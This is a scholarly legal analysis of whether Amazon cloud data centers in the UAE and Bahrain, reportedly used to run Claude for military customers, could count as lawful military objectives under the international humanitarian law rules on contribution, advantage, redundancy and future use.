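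Amazon is Claude's main cloud provider, and in November 2024 Anthropic joined Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir to sell Claude to defense customers. Just Security infers that Claude's use in the war "presumably relied on Amazon data centers". That is reasonable for Amazon's network as a whole, but it does not identify a region or a building. Amazon can run the same model in many places, including the regions it reserves for the Pentagon. The reports about Claude do not rule out that every request from American forces went to machines in the United States.

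For Bahrain, there is a small piece of evidence against the idea. In December 2025, the country's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) welcomed Amazon's plan to introduce Bedrock there, in *AWS Bahrain launches Amazon Bedrock in partnership with Information & eGovernment Authority* (2025). Bedrock is Amazon's standard service for offering AI models to its cloud customers, and it was apparently not yet available in Bahrain ten weeks before the first strikes. The announcement gives no starting date and does not mention Claude. Amazon could have opened the service by March or made a separate arrangement for a military customer, but nobody has reported either.

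### Distance and delay

Latency, the time data takes to travel, might have given American forces a reason to use machines in the Gulf despite the rules. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that delay is the main obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations, and that militaries therefore try to move computing close to the fighting. They think that if anyone was using the Amazon sites for military purposes, it was more likely to run AI than to store data.

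The strength of this argument depends on the task. Dubai is roughly 11,000 kilometers from Virginia. Light travels through fiber-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a message and its reply need at least a tenth of a second, and somewhat more on real networks. That delay could make a system that steers a drone or intercepts a missile fail. It would hardly matter to an analyst who asks a language model to sort intelligence reports, since the model may take several seconds to write its answer. The reported American use of AI, drawing up and ranking lists of targets over a day, looks much more like the analyst's task.

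Forces that need very fast responses have alternatives to a commercial cloud region. They can put computers on a weapon or vehicle, which engineers call edge computing. Amazon also makes self-contained data centers for the Defense Department that can operate in places with little infrastructure. One of these on an American base could provide nearby computing and still comply with the location rule.

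The DISA rule also weakens the argument because it covers data that a company processes as well as data it stores. Klonowska and Schmitt discuss it as a limit on storage, which makes AI use seem easier to reconcile with American practice. If an American unit sent surveillance images to an AI model in Dubai, the images would be government data, and the company would need authorization to handle them there even if it deleted them immediately. American forces might have sought an exception to reduce latency, but a possible motive doesn't show that they obtained one.

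### The Gulf and Israeli governments

There is better evidence of use by the host states' own governments. In the UAE, the telecommunications group e& sells the UAE Sovereign Launchpad, a service that runs in Amazon's UAE region. Government agencies can use it for all workloads except those classified Secret or Top Secret, according to the press release *UAE Sovereign Launchpad offered by e& and powered by AWS* (Kyodo News PR Wire). The head of the country's Cybersecurity Council told Computer Weekly that the service would speed up the adoption of cloud and AI by government bodies and regulated industries. It followed an alliance between the two companies aimed at the public sector and industries such as healthcare, finance, and oil and gas, which Amazon announced in *AWS and e& enter into $1 billion-plus agreement* (2024).

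This is good evidence that Emirati agencies could run government work on Amazon's machines, but it does not show that the armed forces did. The limit on secrecy should keep out most war plans and sensitive intelligence, the workloads that would do most to make a building a military objective. It still allows a defense ministry's routine administration and less secret work that could contribute to the war, such as arranging transport or ordering spare parts.

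Bahrain's government depended on the cloud even more heavily. iGA (2023) announced that 72 government entities had moved more than 85% of their processes and systems to the cloud, and credited the country's partnership with Amazon. Four new government organizations had been set up entirely on the cloud. The areas it named include municipalities, urban planning, health, finance and education. iGA did not list the 72 entities or mention the armed forces, the police or the intelligence services. Amazon's *AWS fact sheet Bahrain* says that the opening of the Bahrain region in 2019 allowed data to be stored and processed locally.

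At the same time, iGA was preparing national data centers for government systems that could not move to an outside cloud. These probably included military and security systems, although iGA did not name them. The 85% figure is therefore strong evidence of state use but weak evidence of military use, since state users include bodies such as health ministries and city councils, which are civilian even when their government is at war.

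Israel's military is a known Amazon customer. The Intercept reports that Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the Ministry of Defense and state-owned weapons companies, under a contract called Project Nimbus. But Moffet and Travers write that the project involves server farms in Israel, so the Israeli military has less need for Amazon's Gulf regions.

However, Just Security reports that Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. The case shows that a military may keep sensitive intelligence in a foreign commercial data center, and that the public may learn of it only much later. Israeli use of the Gulf sites is therefore conceivable, but neither account mentions any.

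### Storage, AI and administration

"Military use" can mean anything from ranking targets to keeping payroll records. The evidence for the Gulf sites differs by the kind of work.

| Kind of use | Evidence pointing toward the Gulf sites | Evidence pointing away | How plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing military data | Israel's reported use of a Dutch site shows that militaries sometimes store intelligence abroad | US location rule; Emirati limit on secret workloads | Unlikely for sensitive US data; uncertain for other states |
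| Running AI models | Reported US use of Claude; the latency argument | US location rule; reserved Pentagon regions; computing on bases | Possible, but nobody has linked it to these sites |
| Training AI models | None specific to the Gulf | Training does not need to be near the fighting | Least likely |
| Ordinary administration | Large government cloud programs in both host states | No named military customer | Most likely |

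Training is the process of building or adjusting a model before people use it. It can take weeks, so saving a fraction of a second by doing it near the front makes no difference to a military. The only training site The Intercept identifies for Claude is an $11 billion Amazon data center in Indiana with 500,000 chips.

Running a finished model is more plausible, because a nearby user might benefit from the shorter distance. As Klonowska and Schmitt suggest, it is probably the most likely use of the Gulf sites that would clearly help an army fight. But American forces would have needed an exception to the location rule to do this, and there are no reports of Emirati, Bahraini or Israeli forces doing it at these sites.

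Of the possible military uses, ordinary administration by a Gulf defense or security ministry requires the fewest assumptions. The host governments were already moving routine work to Amazon, and the Emirati service accepted anything classified below Secret. This use would also help Iran's legal case least. Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data center would not contribute effectively to military action if it merely stored personnel records for civilian government employees who have no part in military capabilities. A system used to send fuel and ammunition to units in the field would give Iran a much stronger case, even if its operators called it administration.

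## When military use makes a data center a lawful target

Whether any of these uses could have turned an Amazon building into a lawful target depends on how Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I defines military objectives. They are objects that meet two conditions:

- Contribution: they "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action".
- Advantage: destroying, capturing or neutralizing them, even in part, offers "a definite military advantage" in "the circumstances ruling at the time".

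Gill, Geiß and colleagues (2017), in *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law*, found no reason to give states outside the Protocol, such as Iran and the United States, more freedom in interpreting these words, because the customary rule is identical to the treaty text. They wrote as a study group of the International Law Association (ILA), a private body of international lawyers, so their conclusions are influential but not binding.

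The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein argues that destroying an object that contributes to military action will "almost automatically" bring a military advantage. On this view, an attacker would have to prove only the contribution. Some members of the ILA group thought this might be true of weapons and other objects that are military by nature, but the group rejected it for everything else. It accepted that few objects meet one condition but fail the other, and suggested internet cables and routers as an example, because data takes another path when one breaks. Cloud computing works around failures in a similar way, so the advantage condition could decide the status of a data center.

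### One building at a time

An attacker has to judge each object separately. Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that a sector, an industry or a network cannot be a military objective, and that showing one bridge is a military objective does not show that another is. Gill and colleagues define an object as a single building or structure. If a school or factory consists of several buildings, only the ones that armed forces use can become military objectives. In doubtful cases, such as two adjoining houses, Gill and colleagues would draw the boundary as narrowly as reasonable.

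By this measure, Amazon's cloud and its UAE region are not objects. An availability zone is an object only if it consists of a single building.

In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at the US Military Academy at West Point, divide a data center into three parts that they would evaluate separately: the building with its power and cooling, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. Klonowska and Schmitt treat the building and servers as one object. The difference is small for a drone strike, since an explosion and fire will seldom destroy one rack of servers and spare the next. It matters more where the generators are in a separate building, which would contribute to military action only if it powered servers that an armed force was using.

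### Nature, location and present use

An object is military by nature if its inherent character is military. A warplane is a military objective even when it is parked in a hangar. A 2019 French government position puts armed forces' workstations and military command and surveillance networks in this class. The NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Tallinn (CCDCOE) reproduces that position in *Military objectives*. A data center that an army built for its own command systems would probably be military by nature too.

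A commercial data center would not be a military objective by nature. Schmitt writes that no civilian infrastructure can qualify this way. However, most of the experts behind the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, a non-binding restatement that Harvard University published in 2009, thought that factories, power plants and transmission facilities could become military by nature in some circumstances. The ICRC objected that an inherent characteristic cannot be temporary, and Gill and colleagues unanimously found no legal basis for the experts' view. The ICRC's objection is convincing because status by nature normally lasts as long as the object keeps its character. Applying it to a commercial data center could make the building seem a permanent target, even after its last military customer had left.

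Location refers to the military value of the place itself. Gill and colleagues describe such a place as one that an army must seize or keep its enemy from seizing. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* gives as examples a high point for observation and a choke point for troop movements. Data centers seldom occupy such sites.

Writers on data centers often use "location" more loosely. Alcala and Nasu apply it to a center on a military base, and Moffet and Travers to one inside a secure military area. On the stricter reading, a building does not become a target merely because its neighbors are targets. The disagreement has little practical effect, since a data center on a base probably serves the forces there and would qualify as a target through its use. France also counts places used to launch cyberattacks. The Amazon buildings were not on American bases, and Iran did not claim that their location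 had military value.

The main ground for targeting a data center that is already running is its present use, because purpose covers intended future use. The closest everyday comparison in the *Expert Q&A* is civilian communications equipment that carries military orders and intelligence. Moffet and Travers apply the same idea to data centers that process targeting data, run command networks or store military intelligence. Buzatu sees a serious case for military status if a center is "materially sustaining" such work.

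The share of military work does not matter at this stage. A center used "solely or primarily" for military applications is targetable, as Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept, but one with far less military work can also qualify. Gill and colleagues consider it irrelevant whether military use exceeds half of the total, and give the example of a single power plant that supplies both a military camp and a hospital. By the same reasoning, one important military workload could be enough in a data center whose other customers are shops and banks, provided that destroying the center also offers a definite advantage.

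### How close the contribution must be to the fighting

Lawyers disagree on what makes a contribution "effective". Klonowska and Schmitt quote three standards:

- The US Defense Department writes in its *Law of War Manual* that the contribution "need not be 'direct' or 'proximate'".
- The Air and Missile Warfare experts require it to be "actual and discernible, not merely hypothetical or speculative".
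- The ILA group requires "a proximate nexus between the object and the fighting".

The Air and Missile Warfare standard concerns whether a contribution is real, whereas the American and ILA standards concern how closely it is connected to the fighting. A contribution can be real but remote, as when a bakery feeds the workers who build trucks that an army later buys.

The American and ILA standards conflict in wording but often lead to the same result. Gill and colleagues accept that fuel plants, bridges and the electrical grid can qualify, although none of these is a weapon. Schmitt, who belonged to the ILA group, writes that a contribution need not be direct or indispensable but cannot be remote, and he includes the logistics that keep an army supplied. The standards differ most on objects that only earn money for a war, since the United States accepts some of them as targets and the ILA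 group does not.

Intelligence storage will usually meet all three standards. If an army keeps this week's drone video and intercepted calls in a commercial data center, and its analysts use them to plan attacks, the center's contribution is real and closely connected to the fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt call the contribution self-evident for any center that stores and processes military intelligence. An old archive that nobody consults is a harder case. Its contents may still be secret, but secrecy alone does not help anyone fight. If the army has no current use for the archive, its contribution is hypothetical and does not meet even the Air and Missile Warfare standard.

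An attacker can most easily justify treating a data center as a military target when it runs targeting software. A program that sorts sensor data and proposes targets for the next airstrike meets all three standards, even if the servers are thousands of kilometers from the front. The ILA group's "proximate nexus" refers to how closely the object is connected to the fighting, whatever the physical distance.

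Hosting a personnel database could make a data center a lawful target, depending on whose records the database holds and what the army does with them. The civilian records that Klonowska and Schmitt rule out, such as those of park rangers who work for the US Army Corps of Engineers, do not make it a target under any standard. Hosting a system that assigns pilots to squadrons or calls up reservists probably would under every standard, because the system puts people into combat units.

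The standards could produce different answers about payroll for serving soldiers. Under the American standard, a lawyer could argue that an army that stops paying its troops will eventually fight less well. That argument is much weaker under the ILA group's standard, because the effect on the fighting depends on how long the interruption lasts and how the soldiers react. Klonowska and Schmitt exclude only records of employees who do not support military capabilities "even indirectly", which leaves payroll unresolved.

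They regard the threshold for contribution as relatively low and expect the advantage condition to exclude more targets. That makes sense for data centers, because even when an attacker can show that an army is running something useful in a particular building, it is often harder to show that losing it would weaken the army.

### Training a military model

The Intercept asked whether the Indiana data center where Anthropic built part of Claude had become the equivalent of a bomb factory. Kalpouzos replied that this depends on the facts at the moment the bomb hits. He said that training under way at that moment could make the building a target if an army uses the model in its operations, but past training does not. His examples were fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to improve how a model classifies objects or interacts with users.

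Klonowska and Schmitt also hold that a data center does not qualify as a lawful target merely because someone trained a model there that was later deployed in the conflict. A finished model is a set of files that an army can copy to other machines, so bombing the building where it was trained would leave the army's copy working. Similarly, destroying a bomb factory after it has switched to making tractors does not remove any bombs from the enemy's stores.

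Whether ongoing training makes a data center a lawful target is less clear than Kalpouzos's short answer suggests. Teaching a model to recognize missile launchers in drone images has an obvious military function. Improving how a general-purpose chatbot talks to all its customers has a much weaker connection to the fighting, even if some of those customers are soldiers. The military advantage may also be speculative if nobody knows whether the new version will reach the army before the war ends, although the US Defense Department does not require the advantage to be immediate.

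### What counts as a definite military advantage

The Protocol's negotiators left little guidance on the word "definite". They considered and rejected "distinct", "direct", "clear", "immediate", "obvious", "specific" and "substantial", according to the ICRC's commentary, which Gill and colleagues quote. The official who reported on the drafting did not explain the choice very clearly. Later authorities give the word a more practical meaning. The US Defense Department describes a definite advantage as "concrete and perceptible". The ICRC's commentary excludes attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages" and requires commanders to have enough information to judge the advantage.

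The advantage must also be military, such as weakening the enemy's forces or cutting their communications and supplies. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission confused this point in 2005, when it ruled on Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power plant. It wrote that few military advantages were more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". Iran could use that reasoning to defend its April strike in Bahrain, which it presented partly as a warning to stop assassinations. But Gill and colleagues rejected the remark because it would allow attacks for purely political gain. They also noted that the commission had apparently already found a military advantage, since the plant was meant to supply a port and naval base.

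"In the circumstances ruling at the time" means that an object's status is judged at the moment of the attack. An object can become a military objective when armed forces start using it and become civilian again when they stop. The *Expert Q&A* gives an example from the first day of the war, when a Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The building had been an IRGC facility many years earlier but was civilian when the missile hit it.

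A data center can become or cease to be a lawful target much faster than a barracks can, because a customer can move a workload to another building without moving any equipment. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, told The Intercept that legality depends on what "the specific facility, at the specific moment" is doing for the military. Correct information about a facility's workload may therefore be out of date by the time a drone arrives.

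The timing also weakens the IRGC's July claims. The Bahrain region was idle, so destroying a building there could hardly have deprived an enemy force of anything unless some military workload was still running in the region or was about to return.

Klonowska and Schmitt state the advantage condition more generously in one passage, writing that any reliance by American or other forces on Gulf data centers for operations in the region clearly satisfies it. Taken literally, this comes close to Dinstein's view that advantage follows automatically from contribution. It is also in tension with Schmitt's later statement that lawyers may not presume one condition from the other. An army can rely on a data center every day and still lose very little from its destruction if the same files are available elsewhere.

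### Whether backup copies remove the advantage

Lawyers had noticed this difficulty before the strikes on Amazon. CCDCOE points out that built-in redundancy makes the definition hard to apply to computer infrastructure that soldiers and civilians share. Since March, writers on data centers have given three different answers.

Klonowska and Schmitt hold that destroying one center offers a definite but limited advantage even if the data survives in others. They do not explain in detail what the attacker gains. One possible gain is that an army left with two copies is more vulnerable than an army with three, and may have to use time and computing power to replace the lost one. The drafting history slightly supports their view. If the negotiators rejected the word "substantial", a small advantage can presumably be definite, although the official's uncertainty about their reasons weakens that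 argument.

Alcala and Nasu think that copies elsewhere can remove the military advantage altogether. They write that a server holding sensitive satellite images may contribute to military action, but destroying it might not bring the required advantage if the army stores the same images in several places. They apply the same reasoning to valuable specialized computers when the army has multiple alternatives. The ILA group's example of cables and routers also supports this view. However, Gill and colleagues made an exception for equipment that is hard to replace because of its characteristics or position in the network. They also warned against general statements about computer infrastructure, since some company networks aren't connected to the internet and so have no other path for the data.

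UNIDIR takes the opposite position. It calls definite advantage the crux for data centers and holds that the assessment must be "independent of the existence of redundancy measures". It gives no reason, but two are plausible. Attackers can seldom see how many copies a cloud customer keeps. And if having copies elsewhere meant a building was no longer a military objective, an army could protect its files from lawful attack by copying them to several commercial sites, which would also put more civilian buildings at risk.

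UNIDIR's view is the hardest to reconcile with the treaty. The existence of two other copies is one of the "circumstances ruling at the time", and the wording gives no reason to ignore it. An attacker who does not know about the copies may still have judged reasonably on the information available. That is a reason to excuse a mistake, but it does not justify disregarding copies the attacker knows about.

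Whether to side with Klonowska and Schmitt or with Alcala and Nasu depends mostly on the facts. If software switches to another copy within seconds and the army's analysts notice nothing, the attacker's gain is hard to describe as "concrete and perceptible". If the loss slows the analysts' work, or leaves them with a single copy that the attacker can also reach, the gain is real even if it is small.

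Alcala and Nasu's approach could produce an odd result if lawyers applied it to each building separately. If an army kept copies of its files in three buildings, no single strike would bring an advantage, so no building would be a military objective, even though destroying all three would deprive the army of its files. Lawyers could avoid this result by following the British and German military manuals, which base the advantage on the attack as a whole. An attacker who planned to destroy every copy in one operation could then count the combined result. Gill and colleagues add that the operation must be finite and must not expand to cover the entire war effort, so a vague hope of hitting the remaining buildings someday would not be enough.

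### An example with three zones

Suppose a cloud region has three availability zones, A, B and C, with one building in each. One customer is an army at war with the attacker, and the attacker has reliable information about what the army runs and where. In one version, the army keeps current intelligence files in all three buildings. In the other, it uses a model that selects targets for airstrikes and runs only in building B. The table shows how each view would apply to a strike on a single building.

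| View | Intelligence files in A, B and C; attacker strikes A | Targeting model only in B; attacker strikes B |
|---|---|---|
| Klonowska and Schmitt | A is a military objective, but the advantage is small | B is a military objective, and the advantage may be considerable |
| Alcala and Nasu | A may well be civilian if the other copies serve the army equally well | B is a military objective unless the army has ready alternatives |
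| UNIDIR | A's status does not depend on the copies in B and C; it is a military objective if losing its own files would hurt the army | B is a military objective even if the army could restart the model elsewhere |

For the intelligence files, the choice of view can decide whether the attack is lawful. If building A is civilian, the attacker may not strike it, however few people that would harm. If A is a military objective with little military value, the attacker may consider a strike, but even moderate civilian harm could be excessive.

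Once A is gone, the copies in B and C matter more. If the storage system can withstand the loss of one zone but not two, like Amazon's in the UAE, losing a second zone might make the data hard to reach even if a copy survives in the third. So even on Alcala and Nasu's view, the second building could become a military objective after the first strike, if the attacker had reason to expect this effect.

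All three views allow an attacker to treat B as a military objective if the army cannot quickly run the targeting model elsewhere, but they differ again if it can. If the army has stored a copy of the model in C and can start it there within a minute, Alcala and Nasu would have reason to doubt the military advantage of attacking B, just as with the files. The advantage is much clearer if C lacks the right chips and the restart takes two days in the middle of an offensive. None of these authors gives a minimum length for the interruption, so commanders would have to judge how long is enough from the pace of the fighting. Spare capacity matters as much as spare copies, because an army that needed new machines to restart its model in Amazon's UAE region could not have started them once the second zone had failed.

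In this version, A and C remain civilian if the army runs nothing there and does not intend to. An attacker who knows only that the model runs somewhere in the region has not yet identified a military objective.

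## Future use, contracts and economic value as grounds for attack

An attacker who cannot show that an army is using a data center may still argue that the army soon will, that the building's owner works for the enemy, or that the building's earnings help to pay for the war. Only the argument about future use has a direct basis in Article 52(2), which lists "purpose" as well as present use. The other two depend on how broadly a lawyer interprets "contribution to military action".

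### Attacking before military use begins

An object's purpose is its intended future use. This criterion allows an attacker to act once the enemy's plan is clear, without waiting until the object is helping enemy forces. The *Expert Q&A* in Just Security gives the example of a civilian building that workers are hardening against attack and equipping with military communications. Ethiopia bombed the Eritrean power plant at Hirgigo while it was still under construction. Gill and colleagues report that the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission found that the plant contributed to military action by its purpose, because Eritrea intended it to supply a port and naval base at Massawa.

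A data center gives fewer outward signs of a change in use, since an army can rent machines that are already running. Alcala and Nasu therefore look for other evidence of intent. In their July 2026 post for the Lieber Institute, based on their article in the Military Law and the Law of War Review, they argue that a data center may qualify as a military objective even when no armed force is using it. In their view, ownership of the computing equipment or a contract for its military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends.

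They go further with hardware, arguing that servers could qualify as military objectives because of their capabilities, whether an army or a private company owns them. One example is a group of unusually powerful computers that an army could use for real-time battlefield simulations. They compare these with El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that supports simulations for the US nuclear stockpile. The comparison shows that armed forces need such machines, but it is weaker evidence about privately owned ones. El Capitan already works for a government weapons program, while a commercial machine of the same power might be used only for weather forecasting.

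The best reason to accept Alcala and Nasu's argument is that equipment can switch to military use quickly. They point out that a 3D printer can go from making prosthetics to making fighter jet parts when someone loads a different file. A rented server can change tasks just as easily. If the attacker has to wait for proof of military use, the army using the server may have finished its work and moved on before a drone arrives.

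The US Navy accepts a version of this reasoning for airfields and bridges. Casey Biggerstaff, an army lawyer who teaches at West Point, quotes its guidance in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). Under that guidance, runways at a civilian airport could become military objectives once the runways at military bases are out of action, because the enemy may need the civilian runways immediately. Biggerstaff applies this reasoning to Russian refineries, arguing that as Ukraine destroys more of the Russian army's usual suppliers, the case grows stronger that the army will turn to the remaining ones.

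Alcala and Nasu also cite history, finding that states have long treated some apparently civilian infrastructure, including oil refineries, as targets because of its design or military potential. This is relevant to how states understand purpose, but older practice is an uncertain guide to the present rule. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* describes the Protocol's targeting rules as reflecting a shared view that some practices of the Second World War should be outlawed. Refineries are also a favorable example, since armies burn large quantities of fuel and a country has a limited number of refineries.

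### How certain the future use must be

Klonowska and Schmitt conclude in Just Security that Iran's strikes were unlawful if no military was using the buildings and none would "almost certainly" have used them later. Gill and colleagues ask for "reasonable certainty", which is far more than conjecture but less than the proof a criminal court would need. A commander must have clear indications that the enemy will use the specific object, and contingency plans that assume the worst do not count. In a typical case, the enemy has decided to use a building but has not yet done so.

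The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, sets a looser test than Klonowska and Schmitt's. According to the passage Biggerstaff quotes, the law sets no particular standard of likelihood, and the test is whether a reasonable attacker would find the available information reliable enough to conclude that the enemy is going to convert the object to military use. A commander who thought military use was probable but not almost certain might meet this test but not Klonowska and Schmitt's. A mere possibility meets neither, because even the looser test requires a conclusion that the conversion is going to happen.

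Schmitt contributed to several of these texts. He edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and belonged to the group that Gill chaired, so the texts' agreement on the need for evidence of intent is less independent than it looks. The reasoning is still persuasive, because if possible future use were enough, an attacker could bomb almost anything that an army might one day find useful.

The main disagreement is over hardware that is merely capable of military use. In his own July article for Just Security, Schmitt excludes "mere capacity for conversion to military use" as a ground for attack. He discusses reported Ukrainian drone strikes on two warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer, which killed eight employees. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that the warehouses supplied parts for drones. Schmitt answers that if they merely held ordinary electronics that could be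 built into a drone, the goods and the buildings would remain civilian until the military bought the parts or someone definitely committed them to military production. If the warehouses regularly passed parts to the military, they were targets because of their present use.

An idle AI chip is much like an unsold electronic component that could go into a drone. The chip could help an army choose targets, but it could equally run a bank's fraud checks. However, a cloud customer can start using a chip within minutes, whereas a buyer of drone parts must collect and assemble them. This makes military use easier, but it does not make an army more likely to choose that chip over another.

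The Navy's runway example does not show that capability alone is a ground for attack either. In that example, the enemy has lost its military runways and has few other places to land, so its next move is predictable. An army that loses a computing site can often send the work to many other buildings, some of them in other countries, which makes it hard to predict which one it will use next.

Alcala and Nasu recognize some of these limits. They reject any presumption that data centers are targetable and require the commander to judge in good faith that the object contributes to military action and that destroying it brings a definite advantage. These conditions exclude many cases, but they do not explain how hardware alone can reveal an enemy's intention, and Schmitt has the better argument on that point.

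### What a contract can prove

Klonowska and Schmitt write that the building itself must serve the military, or be certain to do so, and that a contractual relationship between Amazon and the military is not what matters. Alcala and Nasu accept a contract as possible proof of intended use, but they disagree with Klonowska and Schmitt less than it first appears. They refer to a contract for the military use of particular equipment, while Klonowska and Schmitt are discussing a company's general relationship with a customer. A contract can be evidence of how a building will be used, but it is not a reason to attack everything the contractor owns.

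In the Falklands war of 1982, Britain used merchant ships to carry troops and equipment to the islands, under a government order that let it demand the help of British merchant vessels. Gill and colleagues say that the ships became military objectives once they were carrying troops and equipment. If the order was worded generally, however, it did not make the rest of the merchant fleet targetable. A ship could become a military objective by purpose only when it could be determined that the government was going to require that ship.

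JWCC, the Pentagon's cloud contract, resembles a general order of this kind. No known information links it to a particular building in the Gulf, and the Pentagon's rule on where its data may be kept makes a site in the region less likely.

A contract reserving 500 machines in a named building for an intelligence unit from the following Monday would be much better evidence of future military use, because the army would already have decided to use them. That could satisfy even the near-certainty that Klonowska and Schmitt require. The attacker would still have to know what the machines were for, because a reservation for a recruiting website would prove that an army will use them, but hardly that they will make an effective contribution to the fighting.

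If an army owns unopened servers in a commercial data center, they will probably serve that army, since it has little reason to install them for anyone else. But if the army owns only a share of the company that runs the building, that ownership is almost no evidence of what the next workload will be.

An attacker's strongest evidence would be an order for a particular room or set of machines, but such an order may stay secret. Governments announce large framework contracts, so an attacker who relies on public contracts will tend to have weaker evidence. Iran did not publicly produce either kind for Amazon's Gulf buildings. It reportedly said that the data centers were already supporting its enemies, and did not mention any plan by them to start using the buildings.

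### Companies that supply the enemy

Iran and media close to the IRGC often named companies as targets because they were American or supplied the United States or Israel. There is a serious argument for part of this practice, since a company that writes software for choosing bombing targets may matter as much to an army as a maker of shells did in earlier wars. The Air and Missile Warfare manual lists armaments factories among objects that are military by nature.

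The argument holds for the place where the company does the military work. An arms maker's factory is a military objective, but its ownership does not turn an unrelated sales office into one. Gill and colleagues write that treating everything the enemy owns, or that has some association with the enemy, as a collective target would clearly violate the law. A cloud company's equivalent of the factory is the building that runs the military workload. An attacker that has found such a building can cite its use as grounds for attack and does not need to cite the owner's nationality.

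Human Rights Watch's response to the threats of 14 March against American firms rests on the same principle. It said that American ownership or ties do not in themselves make a company a target. The firms listed that day included the investment company KKR and the consulting firms Boston Consulting Group and Bain & Company, all with addresses in the Dubai International Financial Centre. On the same day a drone apparently struck an office building in the district that also contained restaurants, gyms and grocery stores. Human Rights Watch could not confirm whether there were military targets at any of the sites it investigated, so its response does not rule out that an attack could be justified by what someone was doing inside.

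Iran justified some of its attacks by alleging that American personnel had moved out of nearby bases and into the places it struck. If soldiers were living in a hotel, the hotel could become a military objective because of its use, even if a local family owned it. A consulting firm's American nationality neither strengthens an argument based on use nor substitutes for one.

A company's employees do not become targets just because the company supplies an army. The *Expert Q&A* in Just Security explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by passing on the location of a target. General war production and economic support are too remote to count as direct participation. A technician who replaces broken disks for all of a data center's customers is therefore still a civilian even if one customer is an army, although the building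 may be a target.

Nationality could matter more if Iran defended a strike as a reprisal against the United States. Schmitt writes that a reprisal may be directed only at the state responsible for the earlier violation, and that Iran could not answer American violations by attacking a desalination plant in Kuwait. The case of an American-owned data center is less clear, but because it is in the UAE or Bahrain and serves local banks and ministries, much of the harm would fall on states that had not committed the violation.

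### Objects that help to pay for a war

The United States accepts a wider range of economic targets than most states. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* interprets the definition of a military objective to include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", even if they don't contribute to a specific military operation. The standard example is oil for export. The enemy's army may never use the oil, but its government may buy missiles with the proceeds, so stopping the exports might weaken the army as surely as bombing its depots.

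Biggerstaff gives the most careful defense of this position. He says the United States does not treat income alone as enough to justify an attack, and that an attacker must be able to connect the particular object to the enemy's military operations. He quotes a former Pentagon general counsel who said that each additional link in the chain generally makes the military advantage less certain. The connection is easier to prove when the enemy depends heavily on one source of income. The head of Ukraine's security service has said that oil extraction and refining account for about 90 percent of Russia's defense budget, and Biggerstaff thinks figures like this could help Ukraine justify attacks on some export facilities. He still considers the legality of such attacks too close to call on the public evidence.

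His other example is al-Qard al-Hassan, a financial institution in Lebanon that Israel bombed. Israel's military said Hezbollah, the armed group it was fighting, kept money there and used it to buy weapons and pay fighters. In Just Security's *Targeting Enemy Logistics*, Biggerstaff compares such funds, if the claim is true, to a military treasury. Amnesty International disputed that the institution was a lawful target and called for a war crimes investigation. If Israel was right about the money, this attack is easier to justify than one on oil exports, because the funds would already have belonged to an armed group and had a military use.

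Gill and colleagues say the law should "clearly" reject the war-sustaining position. They consider the link between export income and military action too remote, because an enemy could describe almost any civilian activity as indirect support for the war. They say blockade, which stops ships from reaching or leaving an enemy's coast, is the only lawful method of warfare for targeting the economy that sustains a war. Schmitt reports that most states and commentators also reject the American interpretation. He adds that the effect of lost income depends on markets, national budgets and procurement decisions, and may not reach the battlefield during the war.

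State practice does not clearly support either side. Gill and colleagues found no indication in it that war-sustaining objects qualify as military objectives, but they also cite the legal scholar Ryan Goodman's account of long-standing attacks on such objects by the United States and other states. The United States condemned the sinking of neutral tankers carrying oil out of the Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. In 2026 American forces bombed mine and missile stores on Iran's Kharg Island but spared oil facilities that handled about 90 percent of the country's export capacity. Biggerstaff finds this consistent with requiring a military link, though he notes that it might instead reflect a practical wish to avoid harming the world economy.

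Biggerstaff's version requires an attacker to trace the money to military operations, which turns much of the dispute into one about evidence. But a government that loses one source of income can borrow, raise taxes or cut civilian spending to keep paying for the war. Tracing last year's oil money to a missile factory does not show that the factory will produce fewer missiles if the refinery is destroyed. The critics are right that this makes a definite military advantage very hard to establish.

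Even the American position would not justify Iran's threat to hit every economic center in the region, because the United States does not treat economic centers in general as lawful targets. Biggerstaff writes that economic objects do not become targets merely because they add to the resources available to an enemy. Based on public reports, he thinks Iran deliberately struck civilian objects to cause political and economic harm, which is not a military advantage.

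The Amazon buildings would also be poor candidates for attack on economic grounds. Part of what their customers pay Amazon becomes profit, part of that profit may go to tax, and the US government spends only some of its tax revenue on the armed forces. Closing two data centers in the UAE would not noticeably change what the Pentagon could buy. An argument based on the Emirati economy has the same weakness, because the banks and shops that use the cloud are several steps away from any Emirati military operation.

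### An ordinary data center with idle AI chips

Suppose a commercial data center in a Gulf state contains 4,000 AI chips. Banks and hospitals are using 3,000 of them, and the other 1,000 are idle because the company keeps spare capacity for busy periods. The company is American, and the attacker is at war with both the United States and the host state. No armed force is using the building. The table shows how each fact the attacker might know would, on its own, affect the data center's status.

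| What the attacker knows | Ground for attack | Likely status of the building |
|---|---|---|
| The idle chips could run military targeting software | Purpose, from hardware | Civilian, because nothing shows that an army intends to rent them |
| The company has a general contract to sell computing to the US military | Purpose, from a contract | Civilian, because the contract does not point to this building |
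| The host state's army has reserved the idle chips from next week to select targets for airstrikes | Purpose, from a specific decision | Military objective, if the army could not easily do the work elsewhere |
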